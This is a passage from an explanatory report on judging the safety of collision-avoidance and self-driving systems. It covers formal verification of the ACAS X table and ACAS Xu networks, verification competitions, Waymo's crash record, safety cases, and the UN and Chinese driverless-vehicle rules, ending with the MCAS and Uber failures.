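Many of the other counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. When the team ran a selection as full encounters, the system resolved many of them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved more lenient "safeable" regions, in which later advice can still prevent a near collision. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about pilots. These remaining cases deserve more attention, because the first advice may leave no safe correction.

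#### What the table check left out

The check covered only the grid points. Interpolation between them can produce advice that appears at neither neighbouring point. Suppose that "climb" scores 10, "descend" 0 and "level off" 6 at one point, and "climb" scores 0, "descend" 10 and "level off" 6 at the next. Halfway between, "climb" and "descend" both average 5, so the advice is "level off", which still scores 6. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe the check as a thorough test of the table, not a verification of it.

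They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft and an intruder flying in a straight line at constant speed, and they left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground or for coordination with a second equipped aircraft. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, allowed the intruder to manoeuvre by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. They proved conditions under which the pilot who receives the advice can always avoid the intruder, however it manoeuvres within a known acceleration limit. The limit is needed because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft.

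All these proofs assume that the pilot follows the advice. Such proofs therefore could not have ruled out the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, which happened after TCAS and air traffic control had given conflicting instructions.

### From table entries to network outputs

A computer cannot list every possible input to a neural network, because the inputs vary continuously. Reluplex, a tool from 2017, made it possible to prove statements about small networks anyway. It works on networks whose units compute $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs. Each unit is either "off" and outputs zero, or "on" and outputs $z$.

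For a fixed choice of which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can then determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. But the 300 units of one ACAS Xu network allow up to $2^{300}$ such choices. Reluplex rules out most of them without trying them one by one, but the computation required can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

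Most of its successors work with bounds. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

and suppose that engineers want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each unit on its own can reach 1, so adding the two limits gives only $y \le 2$, which is too loose. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. For positive $x$ the second unit is off and $y = x \le 1$, and for negative $x$ the first unit is off and $y = -x \le 1$. Both cases satisfy the claim, which completes the proof. On a large network, most of the skill lies in computing tight bounds and choosing good splits. Davis (2026) sped up two leading tools, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, by having them look ahead at the effect of possible splits before choosing one.

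In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) used Reluplex to check neural networks against the safeable regions. They built VerticalCAS, a much simplified system modelled on an early version of ACAS X, and trained nine networks to reproduce its table. Because Reluplex handles only straight boundaries, they replaced the curved edges of each region with line segments, placed so that the unsafe side could only grow. They then ran 42,032 queries, each checking whether any input in a small range produces unsafe advice although safe advice exists.

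After 11 hours of computing, 3,957 questions, or about 9%, had returned a counterexample. Most commonly, the networks reported no conflict when the pilot needed advice. A few of the counterexamples may be false alarms caused by the enlarged unsafe regions, and some of the genuine faults may come from the table that the networks imitate.

That 9% is a share of questions and the 2.3% for ACAS X is a share of grid points, so the two figures cannot be used to rank the table against the networks. The network check was more complete, though, because when Reluplex finds no counterexample, it has proved the claim for every value in the range, including values between grid points, which a grid check would miss.

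### From one output to a whole encounter

Most proofs about the ACAS Xu networks concern a single output. A typical property is that the network advises a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This property is open-loop because it ignores what happens after the advice. A system could satisfy it every second and still cause a collision by alternating between advising left and right turns. Closed-loop safety requires that the whole sequence of advice and movement never ends in a near collision.

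Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove closed-loop safety for the 45 networks across their full operating range. They simplified the task as far as they reasonably could by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each piece of advice instantly and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A system that fails under these conditions can hardly be considered safe under realistic ones.

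Their method has two main ideas. One is to round the state before it reaches the network, for example to the nearest 500 feet and 100 feet per second. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and the computer can simply run it on each one. The other is to work backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into small groups by position, speeds, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft are changing altitude relative to each other. The coarsest version had 1,267,200 groups.
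2. For each group, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This is possible because the advice fixes the rate of turn.
3. Run the networks on the rounded states at that earlier moment, and discard every state in which they would have given different advice.
4. Repeat, one second at a time. If no states remain, the group is unreachable and therefore safe. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system first becomes active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.
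5. Replay that encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, make the rounding finer and search again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that also failed without rounding. In one such encounter, a slow drone is advised to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but cannot get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range or adding "do not turn" as an option. The failure looks like a limit of the design, and a perfect copy of the table might fail in the same way.

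In another encounter, which they found more worrying, the intruder approaches from behind, and the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into that path. Designers often judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the equipment. A good result can hide encounters in which the equipment causes the collision, as the advice not to climb did in the ACAS X table.

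A third failure suggests a problem with how the network receives its data. Over 159 seconds, the drone comes into conflict with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the end, the intruder passes directly behind the drone, so the input angle jumps from −180 to +180 degrees although the aircraft have barely moved. At the same moment, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

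#### Where safety could be proved

Most failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with only fast drones. Using finer rounding, they proved the rounded system safe for drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. For speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and the search found a near collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

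The proved range is about 1,100 to 1,320 km/h, which is faster than an airliner cruises, so it excludes nearly all ordinary drone flight. The proof also applies only to the rounded system. The original networks receive unrounded values and could in principle give different advice for values that fall between the rounded ones.

The same networks look much safer in random simulation. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, matching the size of an earlier evaluation of the prototype. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch averaged about 17 near collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the altitudes were converging, there were about seven in 150 million. Simulation also missed whole classes of failure. Among encounters at the same altitude, it found no near collisions with the drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at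 882.

These networks were an early prototype, so the results do not show that any version of ACAS Xu in service is unsafe. They do show how a simulated failure rate differs from a proof. Engineers can use simulation with realistic traffic to find out how often the system fails, but they need a search like Bak and Tran's to find out whether it can fail at all.

### Why these proofs worked

These results depend less on the form of the logic than on how small and precisely defined the problem is. Researchers could find flaws in both the table and the networks because a few numbers describe an encounter, a near collision has an exact definition, and aircraft follow simple equations of motion. Bak and Tran's method runs a network without analysing its internal structure, so it would work equally well on written rules or a table.

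Written rules also need such a search. An engineer can read the rules of TCAS and work out what it will advise, but whether that advice keeps two aircraft apart depends on speeds, accelerations and delays that the rules do not determine. Bastani and colleagues extracted a small, fully readable decision tree for playing Pong from a neural network, but they still needed a solver to find the position from which it lost.

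The table was easier to repair than the networks would be. The timing error in ACAS X led to changes in its timing components, but engineers who retrain a network to remove a bad turn must repeat the whole proof.

### Why camera images are different

None of the three conditions holds for a network that drives from a camera. The most obvious obstacle is the number of possible inputs. The camera image that ALVINN used in 1989 had only 960 pixels. Even if each pixel were rounded to black or white, there would be $2^{960}$ possible images, about $10^{289}$, compared with fewer than $10^{12}$ grid points for ACAS X. A modern car has several cameras with millions of pixels each.

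Pedestrian detection also lacks a requirement that can be stated formally. "Within 500 feet" can be written as a formula over the inputs, but nobody can write a formula that is true of all images containing a pedestrian and no others, which is why engineers use a network. A closed-loop proof would also require a model of how each image changes as the car moves, including shadows, reflections and other people.

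Researchers usually prove only local robustness. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and prove that the classification stays the same when every pixel changes by up to a small amount. The proof does not cover the next image the vehicle's camera records, and fog or snow changes the pixels by far more than these proofs allow.

Another approach puts a second network in front of the one under test. The second network generates images from a few numbers, so the proof covers those numbers instead of pixels. In one such benchmark, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The benchmark has only four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. The result holds for every image the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well those images match the images from the real camera.

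### What the tools could handle in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares tools that prove open-loop properties. Seven tools completed the 2025 edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The time limits for all the questions in a benchmark could add up to no more than six hours. The benchmarks varied enormously in size:

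| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools had to decide |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten properties of the turn advice |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Same label after small changes to every pixel |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after small changes to every pixel |
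| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them |

ACAS Xu has become easy to verify. When researchers first posed the ten properties, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 questions. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now shows users of a commercial toolbox how to check the properties.

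The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082. That total is weak evidence about large networks, because 1,080 of the questions came from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The VGG16 benchmark shows that tools can at least attempt a network with 138 million parameters, but in some of its questions only one pixel changes. In another benchmark, for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

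The tools can be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues recorded five incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came second in the competition. They also found inputs that violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another, because the machines rounded arithmetic differently. An assessor would therefore want evidence that the proof holds for the network as it runs on the vehicle's computer, and ideally a proof that a separate program can check. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

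#### Closed-loop proofs remain small

A second competition covers networks that control a moving system. The competing tools use reachability analysis, which computes a region that contains every state the system could reach. Some vehicles run similar calculations on board to check a plan before following it. In July 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

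In a benchmark close to everyday driving, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's distance to the vehicle in front, which starts roughly 80 to 100 metres ahead and suddenly slows down. The tool CORA proved in about three seconds that the car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The network receives speeds and distances directly, so the proof assumes that perception has measured them correctly.

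The VerticalCAS benchmark covers ten seconds of an encounter, starting with the intruder between 129 and 133 feet below a descending aircraft. CORA proved safety for two of four initial descent rates and found near collisions for the other two, assuming the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the worst permitted acceleration, only the slowest descent was safe. Each result took less than a quarter of a second but applies only to that four-foot range of starting altitudes.

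Longer or more complicated tasks are still hard to verify. For a spacecraft docking controller with two layers of 256 units, the region CORA computed grew so large that the result was inconclusive, although the simulated runs looked stable. At every step, the tool has to enclose the true set of states in a simpler shape, and the excess accumulates. Sasaki and colleagues report that very large networks of the kind used in many real applications still cannot be verified.

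The way a neural network is trained affects how easy it is to verify. In a benchmark where a robot drives around an obstacle, the verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way. It took 2.3 seconds for a controller of the same size trained on whole sets of slightly different states instead of single states.

A drone can also round its measurements in flight before passing them to the network. A proof like Bak and Tran's then applies directly to the system in use, within the assumptions about sensors and motion. The network behaves like a large lookup table that a computer can check case by case, however many layers it has. Bak and Tran expect a small loss of performance and suggest that the approach could appeal to certification authorities. It works only while the inputs are few enough to enumerate, so in a car it might suit a controller that receives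 distances and speeds, but not the network that extracts them from camera images.

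## Judging a system by its record: road miles, simulation and safety cases

Crashes are easy to count, even when the driver is a neural network that works from camera images and is too large to read and, so far, too large to prove safe. Counting them doesn't require knowing how the software works, so the same statistics apply to written rules, a table and a network. The strength of the evidence depends on how rare the harm is and how many miles the same software has driven.

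### How many miles are enough

The formula for failure-free flight hours also works for miles. If a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death, then with 95% confidence its death rate is below about $3/n$. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, put the national rate for 2024 at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. To show that it at least matches this rate, a fleet would have to drive

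$$n = \frac{3}{1.2 / 100{,}000{,}000} = 250 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. If human drivers improved to 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance would rise to 273 million.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 250 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by having none. A fleet with half the human death rate would still have only a 22% chance. One death raises the required distance to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8 billion miles at the human rate.

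Researchers therefore count kinds of harm that are more frequent than deaths. In the cities where Waymo operates, human-driven vehicles are in about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. If an automated fleet drove about 14 million miles without such a crash, that would be enough evidence that its rate is no higher. This approach assumes that a fleet with fewer serious injuries also has fewer deaths.

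Near misses are even more frequent. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of human drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is not yet known whether close following predicts a network's crashes equally well, because a network may make different mistakes from a human driver.

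### Software updates

All these calculations assume that the software stays the same. Waymo drives over 4 million miles a week, so it could cover 250 million miles in about 14 months. If a fleet of that size received a new driving network every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. A month without a death would show only that that version's death rate was below about 17 per 100 million miles, which is 14 times the human rate.

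To count the older miles as well, the company has to argue that the new version drives like the old one in the situations that matter. Engineers can replay recorded situations in simulation and compare the two versions. But retraining may have introduced dangerous differences that are too rare to appear in the replays.

Simulation also adds miles cheaply, but the same formula then bounds the failure rate only in the simulated world. Even a billion simulated miles provide no evidence about how the system handles a kind of reflection that the simulator can't render.

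### Why aviation cannot test its way to safety

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical test could show that hand-written software meets the failure rates aviation demands. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340 years on a thousand computers running at once.

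Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of tracking how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolating. Each new failure takes longer to appear as the software improves, so confirming the trend at the required level of reliability takes about as long as testing directly.

The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions and run them together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion uses. But teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If only 1% of each version's failures are shared, they fail together about once in ten million uses, a thousand times as often. Checking by experiment that shared failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system.

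Human driving is a much lower safety standard for cars than the one aviation uses. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 2.8 million hours, roughly 360 times the rate that aviation allows for catastrophic failures. A large robotaxi fleet can collect meaningful evidence of whether it meets the human standard.

### Waymo's crash record

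By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the cars' crash rates alongside a human-driver benchmark and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
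| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human-driven cars collide, the human total includes both cars' miles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

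The figures for serious crashes imply that Waymo had three, against 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A standard 95% interval around three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99% if the benchmark is exact. The advantage is therefore well established, but three crashes are too few to measure its size precisely.

Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but at the benchmark rate human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none over that distance. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where the benchmark rate implies about ten, and that is very unlikely to be luck.

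The reduction also varies with the type of crash. These figures are for crashes with any reported injury:

| Crash type | Benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

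Front-to-rear crashes account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. No driving policy could prevent all of them, because even a well-driven car can be hit from behind, but the counts do not distinguish crashes in which the Waymo car was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against a benchmark of 13, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

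An earlier peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles and 11 crash types. Waymo reported reductions of 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 96% for injury crashes at intersections. The reductions are now 93%, 86% and 96%, and nearly four-fifths of the miles are new. This partly answers the worry about updates, because it suggests that Waymo's process for approving new versions has worked on average. The record is still weak evidence about any one version and can't rule out a single bad release.

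### What the comparison leaves out

The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest part of the comparison to dispute. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries, but the true share may vary by city. Removing the correction would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.6 and the reduction from 82% to about 74%, so the correction affects the size of the result much more than its direction. The benchmark for serious crashes is not corrected this way.

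Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious, and it marks the crash as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report in time. Only three serious crashes are on record, so if three unknown crashes were also serious, Waymo's rate would double, though it would still be about 90% below the benchmark.

Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data omit human-driven vehicles that were involved in a crash without contact. That makes the comparison fair, but if a Waymo car brakes oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash does not count.

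The comparison omits some driving conditions and does not adjust for others. None of the five cities gets much snow. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so the benchmark cannot account for the hours when the cars operate. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results are therefore little evidence of how safely the cars would drive on rural roads in winter.

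The benchmark driver is also an average that includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo uses a stricter comparison for simulated conflicts, an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but it cannot turn this into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo's advantage looks large enough to remain under a stricter standard. If careful drivers had a quarter of the average rate of serious crashes, a benchmark based on them would still predict 14 or 15 such crashes, compared with Waymo's three.

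The record's main limitation for comparing rule-based and learned methods is that it covers the whole service. Waymo's cars combine learned driving with detailed maps, restricted areas and a separate layer that checks each path. The crash rate cannot show how much each part contributes, or how the network would drive without the checks.

#### Other operators

American operators of automated vehicles must report their crashes to NHTSA, but the reports do not have to include mileage. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, wants NHTSA to require it, because crash counts alone are not enough to judge safety. The organisation also wants operators to report whether a remote worker was helping the car.

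Tesla publishes miles between collisions for its supervised driving system. These figures measure the driver and the software together, because a human driver watches the road and can take over. Miles between collisions are also easy to misread. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per collision adds as many miles as going from 250,000 to 500,000, but the first change cuts the collision rate by 25% and the second by 50%.

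No other operator appears to publish a comparison as detailed as Waymo's. Waymo's record shows what one learned system can do with its particular safeguards, but other companies' learned systems may be much better or worse.

### How to build a safety case

Before releasing a new version, Waymo argues in a safety case that the version is safe enough. It later uses the crash record to check the method, not to decide on the release.

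A safety case begins with a claim, breaks it into narrower claims, and supports each of these with evidence. Take an invented robotaxi that will work in one city district, in dry weather, at up to 50 km/h:

1. The main claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk under those conditions.
2. Engineers list the hazards. One is a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.
3. They turn it into a claim that can fail, for instance that the car avoids the pedestrian whenever an alert human driver could.
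4. They run 3,000 simulated variations, changing the pedestrian's speed, the position of the van and the light. If the car passes them all, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, for situations drawn in the same way.
5. They repeat some of the variations on a test track with a dummy, to check that the simulator predicts where the real car stops.
6. They compare the variations with recordings from the district, to check that the simulated pedestrians behave like the real ones.

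The result of step 4 is worthless without steps 5 and 6. A reviewer should spend the most time on links like these. The case also has to cover what the car does outside the permitted conditions, such as when it starts to rain.

HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, uses "safety argument" to mean the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. The argument must include reasons why the evidence is complete enough, which test results alone don't provide. HORIBA MIRA proposes that the manufacturer write one safety case for the vehicle and the operator write another for its deployment. Good brakes are evidence for the vehicle case, and a plan for reaching a stranded car would belong in the deployment case.

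A safety case can combine readable code, proofs, simulated tests and road miles. Its weakness is that the company that wants to sell the vehicle usually writes it. Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

### UN Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules take two forms to suit two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale and other member countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as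 the United States.

Neither regulation is binding yet. The formal notification by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had instead expected the framework to take effect about a month after the vote. Each country decides separately whether to put the global technical regulation into its own law. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

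The rules ask for five main things:

- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, meaning an organised way of finding and handling hazards from development until the vehicles leave service. Internal and external auditors check it.
- It submits a safety case that covers the conditions in which the system may drive, such as road types, speeds, weather and lighting.
- It tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that the simulator is credible.
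- It monitors the vehicles in service, notifies the authority of critical events quickly and reports wider trends periodically.
- Each vehicle records safety-related data in a form that investigators can retrieve.

The authority reviews the safety case and may run its own tests. Draft guidance would let it choose test situations inside, at the edge of, or outside the permitted conditions.

The requirements for driving itself are qualitative, with no maximum crash rate. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". In March the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

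#### The competent and careful driver

The overall standard requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that leaves it to each manufacturer to explain how it applies this standard. One approach is to model a reference driver, such as one who brakes hard after a fixed delay, and require the system to avoid every crash that this driver would avoid. Another is to specify the behaviour expected of a careful driver. The proposal does not assume that either approach is better.

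Consumer Reports objects that a standard based on a hypothetical driver needs objective criteria. Without them, two manufacturers could choose reference drivers with different reaction times and both claim to meet the standard. A record like Waymo's does not automatically meet the standard, because it is based on a comparison with average drivers.

#### Learned and written logic under the same rules

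Khastgir (2026), whose research group at the University of Warwick contributed to the regulation, describes it as technology-neutral in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*. Sidley likewise finds that the draft prescribes no particular technology. A manufacturer can therefore submit a system that uses written rules or an end-to-end network and face the same requirements. The regulation has nothing comparable to the cap that the draft aviation standard puts on learned components.

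The same requirement can still be harder to meet with a network than with written rules. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs calls for the manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision during testing and, if the system contributed, to show how it has dealt with the factors behind the crash. With written rules, an engineer can often point to the faulty condition. With a network, the engineer may only be able to retrain it and show that the collision no longer happens in repeated tests.

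Japan raised the same problem in October 2026 and asked the UN group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. It cited limited insight into the systems' decisions, difficulty in reproducing their behaviour and trouble finding the causes of accidents. The same month, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, covering data, training, testing and changes, so that authorities would not have to approve the model again after every update. That would suit developers who retrain often, but it would make oversight depend heavily on the audit.

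Britain has also found that Regulation 185 contains some requirements with no matching assessment. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, describes the rules as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

### China's mandatory standard

China's first mandatory national safety standard for automated driving, announced in August 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that the standard covers Level 3 systems, which drive under certain conditions but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human input in designated environments.

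China's safety standard is close to the UN's, requiring the system to be as safe as a "qualified and attentive human driver" doing the same driving. China's representative told the UN working group in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is able to take over, and must show clearly when automated driving is ready, active or off. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must carry out a predefined manoeuvre that brings it to the safest state it can reach. These requirements concern the vehicle's behaviour, so a developer can meet them with written or learned logic, though a written fallback may be the simplest way to provide the manoeuvre.

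The Chinese standard has a fixed date and applies nationwide, whereas countries may adopt the global technical regulation in part or not at all. The Chinese standard will probably matter sooner to a company selling cars in China.

### Whether a good record makes readable logic unnecessary

The case for judging a system by its outcomes is strong when those outcomes are good. Waymo estimated, after 170 million miles of driving, that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, and it cites medical professionals who call such a record a public-health breakthrough. Keeping those cars off the road until someone can read their networks would mean more injuries. Readable logic also does not guarantee a good outcome, since the software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX was written, traced and approved.

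The opposing argument is that an average can hide a rare fault that repeats. Suppose every Waymo car had a fault that caused a serious crash whenever a certain kind of barrier closed across the road at dusk, and that this happened once every 50 million miles. Over 271 million miles, the fault would add about five serious crashes, raising the total from three to eight. That would still be 86% below the benchmark, so the overall result would hardly change.

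Human mistakes vary from driver to driver, but all the cars in a fleet can run the same software and make the same mistake. If a particular kind of serious crash has never happened in 271 million miles, it could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, that would be about once every five months.

Aircraft collision avoidance provides evidence of this weakness, because random simulation of the early ACAS Xu networks missed whole classes of near collision that Bak and Tran's backward search found. That search ran the networks without inspecting their logic, so inspection is not the only way to find rare faults. Inspection takes little effort when the logic is small, as with the two-second braking rule. For larger systems, engineers need targeted simulation, proofs where possible, and investigation of near misses.

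Outcome evidence is the better guide to whether a service should continue in the cities where it already runs. It gives much less support for expanding to snowy roads or deploying a heavily retrained network, and it doesn't identify what needs repair after a crash. Regulators are starting to plan for faults shared by a whole fleet. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules.

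## How each kind fails outside its design conditions

Every decision method depends on assumptions about sensors, traffic and the law, and vehicles regularly meet conditions that break them. Engineers call a system robust if it keeps meeting its requirements anyway, but the word covers three different properties:

- **Robustness to inputs:** the system copes with noisy, missing or manipulated measurements, such as a camera image washed out by low sun or a stop sign with a sticker on it.
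- **Robustness to situations:** it copes with events that its designers did not foresee or that its training data lack, such as a person trapped under the car.
- **Robustness to changed requirements:** it still behaves acceptably, perhaps after a small adjustment, when the law or the operator asks for something new.

A system can be robust to one kind of unfamiliar condition and not to others. A camera network might detect pedestrians reliably in heavy rain, but the car it guides might still drive past a police officer signalling it to stop.

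Aksjonov and Kyrki report their simulated car's ability to satisfy its requirements separately from its "robustness to changing environment", which is closest to robustness to situations. But the car only had to cross an unprotected intersection, so its robustness there is little evidence of how it would handle roadworks or snow.

### Written logic that worked as specified

#### Boeing's MCAS

MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX function that pushed the nose down, followed a short rule. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, it moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail whenever one sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

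MCAS's rules did not cover an angle-of-attack sensor that reads high while the aircraft is flying normally. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the faulty sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the one on the other side of the nose, but MCAS did not use the second sensor.

In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had also assumed pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS command. Boeing had tested such commands in a simulator, but without the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that a failed sensor also triggers.

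Boeing employees raised concerns about MCAS before the crashes, according to the 2020 report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2015, an engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. A test pilot had also taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, whereas federal guidance assumed four, and had called the result catastrophic. Because the rule was short and readable, it was easy to ask the right question about it, but Boeing kept the design.

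#### Uber's test car

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The perception software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle.

The software predicted each object's path partly from its class, and whenever the class changed, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians outside crossings.

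A second rule delayed the braking. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to wait one second after recognising an emergency, to avoid stopping for false alarms. The wait gave the software time to check the danger and the safety operator time to take over. The car recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, at about 43 mph (69 km/h), and covered roughly 19 metres during the wait. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 15 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build pressure.

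Uber's engineers knew about the delay before the crash because they had chosen it. They were relying on the operator to intervene, but the operator was looking at a phone, and the NTSB named that inattention as the probable cause. The missing provision for pedestrians seems to have become clear only during the investigation. Uber then removed the delay and changed how the software predicted pedestrians' movements.

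#### Cruise's pull-over routine

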